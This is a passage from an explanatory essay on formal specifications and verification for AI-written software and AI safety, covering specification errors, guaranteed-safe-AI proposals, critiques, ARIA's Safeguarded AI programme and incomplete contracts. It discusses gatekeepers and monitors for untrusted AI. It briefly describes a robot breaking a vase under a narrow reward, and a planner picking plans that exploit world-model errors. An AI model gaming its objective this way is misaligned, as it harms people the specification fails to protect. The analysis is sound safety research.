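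Examples also suit the way programmers look for errors. Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where participants decided that an assertion was wrong, they worked through a specific example in which it would fail, usually to confirm a suspicion. Participants who relied on intuition were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. Most of the readers who accepted the faulty assertion about shared elements would probably have noticed the error if asked, "Should `[1,1,2]` and `[1,4]` give an empty list?"

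However, TiCoder can generate a useful question only if the candidate programs behave differently. If the candidates all reflect the same misreading of the request, they behave alike, and there is no difference to ask the user about. The user's answers also cover only the examples shown. Several specifications may fit all of those answers, and a person or a tool has to choose among them.

### Where the checking stops

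Even a better verifier could not prove that the specification *S* matches the intention *I*, because it would need *I* in a form that it can read. Writing *I* down in that form would produce another specification, *S*′. The verifier could then prove *S* = *S*′, but whether *S*′ = *I* would still be unproven. A third specification, added to check *S*′, would also have to be checked against *I*. Lahiri therefore argues that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is right.

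SpecGuard illustrates this regress. Biyani and Dvijotham read 60 of the translations behind its proofs and judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. Lean had accepted all 60 proofs, and they were correct for the tasks as translated. To find the bad translations, a person had to compare the Lean text with the original task, and that person could also have made mistakes.

The other methods also depend on a judgement that could be wrong. FAST relies on what a programmer decided a test should expect. In claimcheck, a model judges whether two English texts mean the same thing, after a person has decided what to put in the requirement.

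Still, the methods can change what people have to judge, and a short text, such as the one-line statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, is much easier to judge than a long program. Several people can read a page of conditions slowly and argue about each one, which they could never do for a whole operating system. They can also reuse their judgement. If an AI system rewrites a program fifty times against the same specification, people have to assess the specification only once and the verifier checks all fifty versions, whereas reviewers who rely on reading the code would have to start again with each version.

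A short specification can still be hard to judge. The assertion that nine in ten readers wrongly accepted fits on one line, but it was harder to understand than the short function it described. The developers who used TiCoder had an easier task, because they only had to say whether `[2,2]` was the result they wanted.

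## Which goals cannot be captured in a machine-checkable condition?

A developer who sees `[2,2]` can usually say whether it is the result a list function should return. For many other goals nobody has such a ready answer, or the answer depends on more than the program's output. Four difficulties call for different remedies:

- Nobody has written the goal down. People open PDF files every day, but no document settles exactly which files a PDF reader should accept.
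- The check needs a model of the world. Whether a self-driving car will hit someone depends on its brakes, the road and the pedestrians as well as its code.
- People disagree about the goal. An election rule can be perfectly precise while voters dispute whether it picks the right winner.
- The goal depends on situations nobody foresaw. A contract to deliver peas may not mention the hurricane that wipes out the crop.

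If a goal is unwritten, there is no set *S* to check against. For the car, the behaviours in *B* include what happens on the road, which the code alone doesn't determine. People who disagree have different versions of the set *I*, and where unforeseen situations can arise, *I* isn't settled when somebody writes *S*.

### Goals nobody has written down

Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* compares two imaginary projects. A fully verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, would be extremely expensive, but people know how to build one because they have already verified a smaller compiler. They wouldn't know how to start on a fully verified web browser, because nobody can say precisely what a browser is.

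Successfully verified systems, such as compilers and cryptographic libraries, tend to have stable specifications that can be written in fairly simple mathematics. They also have a clear boundary with their surroundings, and designers and users agree on what should happen at that boundary.

It is hard to write a machine-checkable condition for a valid PDF, even though the format has a well-maintained standard and works on a billion devices. When a file won't open, people blame the PDF reader rather than the program that made the file, so every reader tries to repair faulty files. Each does this slightly differently, so two readers can interpret the same file differently. The company Galois could not say whether most of the files in a large collection of PDFs were good or bad. It spent several years on a formal specification with the association that maintains the standard, but the result neither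 matches what real readers do nor describes what people agree readers should do.

People can sometimes create a specification where none existed, so the essay's conclusion that no precise and coherent specification can be written outside a few domains is too strong. Browsers once guessed at the meaning of malformed web pages, but the HTML standard now defines how to parse every page, including malformed ones. Reaching that agreement took years, and it covers only one part of a browser.

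A weaker version of the claim is convincing. When Galois asks clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour, they often reply that they have never thought about it, so they have to decide while the specification is being written. A model that proves theorems easily can't make this decision for them, though it can show them sooner that they need to make it.

### Extending proof to the physical world

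*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending proof from what programs compute to what machines do. Powerful hardware would not act until it had checked a proof that the action meets a formal specification. The paper gives the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, manufacture it and spread it with drones. Under the proposal, the design program, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plan could fail at any stage.

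Tegmark and Omohundro reason that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Since checking a proof takes little computation, people could accept work from an AI system they don't trust. Tegmark and Omohundro would leave the specification to humans, with AI helping to make sure it includes every property people want.

They also expect that the most powerful programs in use won't be neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify. Instead, a neural network would discover an algorithm, and an AI system would write it out as ordinary code with a proof. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge this way. The success rates he cites, from the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, don't test this conjecture because they measure how often models can write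 programs to a given specification. They don't show that a network can turn its ability to recognise a pedestrian into code that a verifier can handle.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more general scheme with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
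- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Without a world model, a verifier can show that a robot arm never receives a command to move faster than one metre per second, but not that the arm never hits anyone. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the other vehicles, the pedestrians, the weather and the car's own components. The specification would be a ranked set of rules, including a smaller core that a backup system would keep to when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for.

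A safety specification gets harder to write as the system's task becomes more open-ended. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. The designers could instead forbid advice that the system believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could also try to learn the condition from people's choices, but most kinds of data fit several different accounts of what people value, even in unlimited amounts.

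### What the certificate establishes

Let *W* be a set of world models and δ the risk that people are prepared to accept. A typical certificate would establish that

for every world model *w* in *W*, the probability that the system violates *S* in *w* is at most δ.

People want the same conclusion about the real world, but that requires three more premises, none of which the certificate supports. Some model in *W* has to describe reality well enough, *S* has to exclude the harms people care about, and the machine in use has to be the one in the proof.

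Small errors in the model can add up. Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that provably meets its specification for *n* steps in the model then does so in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)*ⁿ*.

If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step per second, this bound is about 92 percent after a day and 55 percent after a week. The system may well do better, since a wrong prediction need not cause harm. But an AI system that searches the model for the best-looking plan may tend to pick plans that look good only because the model is wrong, and an ε measured in ordinary use would then be too low.

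### The gap between a proof and a machine

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer raised the basic objection that a proof can establish the logical consequences of a program as an abstract object, but cannot guarantee what a computer will do when it runs the program, because that is a physical process. The proof applies to the machine only if the machine behaves as the proof assumes, and people can learn whether it does only from observation.

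Arithmetic has the same limitation. Two plus two is four, but two litres of water mixed with two litres of alcohol make slightly less than four litres of liquid. The mistake is in assuming that the volumes can be added, not in the sum.

Hardware sometimes breaks the assumptions behind a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In some memory chips, for example, rapidly reading one row of cells can change the bits in the next row, a change that no model of the program would predict.

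Fetzer's point is correct, but how much it matters in practice depends on the system. Engineers design processors to behave like their logical description and test them extensively, so it is usually safe to assume that a chip adds correctly. Nobody designed the human immune system to match a description, so a conclusion proved from a model of it would be at least as uncertain as the model.

### No precedent in engineering

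Another reason for doubt is that no technology that acts in the physical world comes with a guarantee of the kind proposed. Nobody can buy a drone with a proof that it will never hurt anyone, or a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it can't make anything dangerous, though either would be worth a lot of money. If such guarantees were close, a few simple examples would probably exist already.

When engineers apply proof to physical machines, it covers much less than their goal. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain internal faults in its landing software, but they didn't prove that the spacecraft would land. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, mostly for reasons other than software.

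The lack of examples is weaker evidence than it seems, because until recently proofs took too much work even for most ordinary software. But AI has mainly made proofs easier to find, and proofs about physical effects also need models of the physical world. To predict what an unknown virus will do to someone, a model would have to represent much of a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. Even a perfect simulation would have to start from measurements of the body far more detailed than anyone can collect.

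More advanced AI might supply better models, but perhaps only after the dangerous systems that the guarantees are supposed to control have already arrived.

A buyer would also have to establish that the synthesiser on the bench matches the one described in the proof, with no faulty parts or hidden additions. This requires physical inspection, possibly repeated for as long as the machine is in use. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on at all. Anyone can recheck a Lean proof on a laptop, but a proof about a physical machine loses most of this advantage.

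### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification and maintains Hypothesis, the Python tool for property-based tests, but he criticises the proposal in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He traces the steps from the properties that should always hold, through specification and implementation, to reality, and sees a substantial difficulty at every step.

His main complaint about guaranteed safe AI is that a world model only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why anyone thinks it would or wouldn't.

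He is harshest about the idea that a DNA synthesiser should prove each product safe for humans, which he likens to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't yet know what all of human DNA does.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small model has billions of numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Tools could simplify the task by treating these parameters as exact real numbers, but computers round (0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly different from 0.3), so he thinks conclusions about exact numbers would be irrelevant to the real system. He also doubts that people will settle for verified tools in place of general AI systems, because explicit software won't match machine learning at what machine learning does best. Besides, a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer.

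The objection about parameters doesn't apply to every version of the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the verifier to check an AI system's output and ignore how the system produced it. For example, the verifier can check a model's plan for an energy grid. That works when there is a plan to check and time to check it, which is rarely the case in a conversation with a chatbot.

### What the proponents reply

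Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. Their most general answer is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and building a world model merely means writing them down. This is a good reply to the claim that world models add a weakness other methods lack, but it doesn't show that the beliefs are true. A long model written in code may also be harder for people to criticise than the plain list of threats that Hatfield-Dodds prefers.

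They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans for harming humanity must be able to predict the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. This is less persuasive, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan that the specification forbids.

Their more practical suggestion is to make the model conservative. Nobody can predict exactly what a pedestrian will do, but a model can allow each pedestrian a set of possible movements, and the verifier has to prove the specification for all of them. A larger set is more likely to include what really happens, but it also rules out more useful actions, because a car that must be safe even if everyone on the pavement runs into the road can barely move down a busy street. The designers have to decide which movements to leave out,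 and the guarantee doesn't cover a person who makes one of them.

When a verifier can't rule out failure, it can also bound the probability of failure. This makes the claim more honest, and regulators already think about aircraft and nuclear power this way. But the bound still depends on the world model, so a claimed risk of one in a billion is believable only if the chance that the model is badly wrong is similarly small.

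The best reply is to choose narrower tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, which is far less than Tegmark and Omohundro ask for. Such a machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences and refuse any that match. The proof would be about sequences of letters rather than human bodies, and could resemble existing proofs about software. It would not cover pathogens missing from the list, or harmless-looking fragments that someone orders separately and joins later.

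This reply answers the objection about missing biology, but it doesn't support the broader claims. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a specification that limits how much disease a newly designed molecule could cause. No list can show that a molecule meets this limit, and a verifier would again need a model of the body.

A specification for a whole machine is sometimes easier to write than one for its parts. Nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of the pixels in a camera image, but engineers can require a self-driving car to keep a minimum distance from every object around it. The cameras still have to detect those objects, so checking the requirement depends on an assumption about how well they work, and that assumption involves the same vague concept.

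### Where the work stands in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple started. The original plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper" that checks it.

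The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI models because ordinary models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary abilities. The £18 million set aside for that work went into tools for modelling and proof.

ARIA then dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, though physical projects already under way will continue to their planned end. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's revised plan of May 2026 for the programme, the pace of progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI models might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, who directs the programme with Dalrymple now an adviser, writes in the plan that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper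 has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

These reasons concern timing and politics, so the change doesn't show that proofs about physical systems are impossible. But it moves the work towards an area where critics already accept that proof is useful. In 2025 Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids and water systems that now communicate over the internet. A firewall decides which data may pass, so most of its specification can describe the data without modelling the water or the people who drink it.

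Research continues on the more ambitious aims. ARIA still funds mathematical languages for describing systems that combine software, physics and chance. Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so the programme also funds ways for people to write and audit both.

Tegmark's group also turned to software. In his 2025 talk, Tegmark said it was verifying the messaging app Signal. Even fully verifying a messaging app wouldn't test whether people can prove what an AI system will do to the world.

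### When people disagree

Better models wouldn't settle what people should want. Suppose that 100 voters rank three candidates as follows:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Ann | Cem | Bob |
| 35 | Bob | Cem | Ann |
| 25 | Cem | Bob | Ann |

The same ballots can elect Ann, Bob or Cem, depending on the voting rule. If the candidate with the most first choices wins, Ann is elected. If the top two go to a run-off, Bob beats Ann by 60 votes to 40. If the winner has to beat each rival in a direct contest, Cem is elected, beating Ann by 60 to 40 and Bob by 65 to 35. A programmer could specify and verify any of these rules quite easily, but no proof can show which one a country should adopt.

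A number in a specification can also hide a choice about how much harm to accept. If a medical device has ten million users and its specification allows one death per million users each year, the device can kill ten people a year and still meet the specification. Patients, manufacturers and taxpayers may reasonably disagree about whether that is acceptable.

Near the end of *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura accepts that the specification of a medical device, a voting system or an AI safety monitor encodes values, and that making it formal doesn't settle who decides what counts as correct. He argues that formalizing the specification does make those values explicit and open to audit, rather than leaving them buried in code.

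He is right about this advantage, provided people can obtain and understand the specification. A voter can object to "the candidate with the most first choices wins" much more easily than to ten thousand lines of election software. But a private specification is no easier to audit than private code, and programmers often misread even one-line assertions. De Moura suggests that AI could explain specifications in plain language. The explanation could omit a politically important condition, so someone would have to check it against the formal text.

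Auditing can also come too late if the people affected had no part in the decision. Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally determine which risks are acceptable. Ammann wants different groups to deliberate, and wants formal bargaining methods that combine their preferences even when these are only partly known. Such methods could show which compromises are available, but they can't remove the disagreement, because somebody has to choose the method and decide who takes part, and those choices also favour some people over others.

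### Incomplete contracts

Even people who agree completely can't write down what they will want in situations they haven't imagined. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that economists and lawyers have studied this problem for decades. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible state of the world. Hardly any contract is complete, because nobody can think of everything and considering unlikely events takes time and money. Some terms would also be useless because a court couldn't tell whether anyone had broken them.

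People also leave gaps in contracts deliberately. If they expect to know more later, renegotiating then or letting a court decide can be better than settling every detail in advance.

The paper compares such contracts with reward functions, which score a learning system's actions, but the comparison also applies to specifications. The condition *B* ⊆ *S* places no constraint on situations that *S* doesn't cover. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to assign the right reward to every possible pair of input and output, and there are far too many pairs to do this.

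Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, a vase of water stands in its path. The robot is rewarded only for moving boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would still walk around the vase.

The worker can do this because her contract contains more than its written terms. Courts read reasonable terms into agreements, and custom adds others. She also knows that if she breaks the vase, she may lose her job, feel ashamed or have to pay for it. Her employer can therefore sign a short contract and rely on law and social norms to cover what it leaves out.

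Adding "do not break vases" to the robot's instructions would not be enough, because how much the vase matters depends on the situation. If the boxes the robot is moving contain medical equipment for badly injured patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless the patients believe it is sacred, in which case they may care very much. A rule that the robot should change as little as possible fails for the same reason, since it requires the same behavior in all these cases.

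Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system would need to predict, as the worker does, what a community would condemn, and count that against an action. They don't propose building one community's values into the system, because values vary too much and depend too heavily on context. They leave open whether societies will also need special legal institutions to settle ambiguities for machines.

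The 2018 paper predates modern language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about vases, hospitals and sacred objects. A current model told to move the boxes would probably go around the vase without being asked. This makes the proposal look more practical than it did then, but it would rely on a model's judgement rather than a check against a fixed rule. A court isn't an automated verifier either, because it hears both sides and can consider facts that nobody thought of when they signed the contract.

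Courts also act mostly after harm has occurred. The threat of a later judgment restrains a worker who has money and a reputation to lose, but it isn't clear what would restrain an AI system in the same way. Its owner has something to lose, so courts could fill gaps by holding the owner responsible. That would encourage the owner to take care, but it wouldn't determine in advance what the system should do.

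Part of the worker's caution, stopping to ask the boss, can be formalised. In Dalrymple and colleagues' design for self-driving cars, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system takes over if they don't. This works for surprises the monitors can detect, such as heavy snow when the model assumes dry roads. But if the box-carrying robot has no sensor or category for vases, its monitors will report that everything is normal.

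### Partial conditions worth enforcing

Many useful conditions avoid most of these difficulties because they forbid one particular harm and leave the wider goal undefined:

| Condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A program never reads or writes outside its own memory | Everything else the program does |
| Nobody can log in without valid credentials | An intruder who has stolen valid credentials |
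| A DNA synthesiser makes nothing on a list of known pathogens | Dangerous sequences that are not on the list |
| An AI chip works only in approved places | What the chip computes there |

Rust's compiler already enforces the memory condition for safe code, whatever the program is for, and Galois gives this as an example of a simple specification. A PDF reader can satisfy the condition even though nobody can define a PDF. The conditions for the synthesiser and the chip depend more on tamper-resistant hardware, so a proof about their software would be only part of the case for trusting them.

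A partial condition is most worth enforcing when the machine can detect the harm at a boundary it controls, such as an incoming order or a login attempt, because it then needs little or no model of what happens outside. It also helps if the prohibition has broad support. For example, people who disagree about the proper uses of biotechnology nearly all agree that strangers should not be able to order smallpox.

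Refusal must also be safe. A synthesiser that wrongly rejects an order delays an experiment, and a person can review the rejection. But a car that stops abruptly on a motorway, or a drug pump that shuts off, can cause the kind of harm its specification was meant to prevent. Designers of such machines must therefore also specify a safe fallback, which again requires a world model.

An unforeseen emergency can make a sensible limit wrong. A maximum dose that protects nearly every patient may be too low for someone with a rare poisoning. A hospital can have its infusion pumps enforce the limit but let two doctors who know the circumstances override it together. The hospital records who did so and why, so that they can answer for the decision afterwards.
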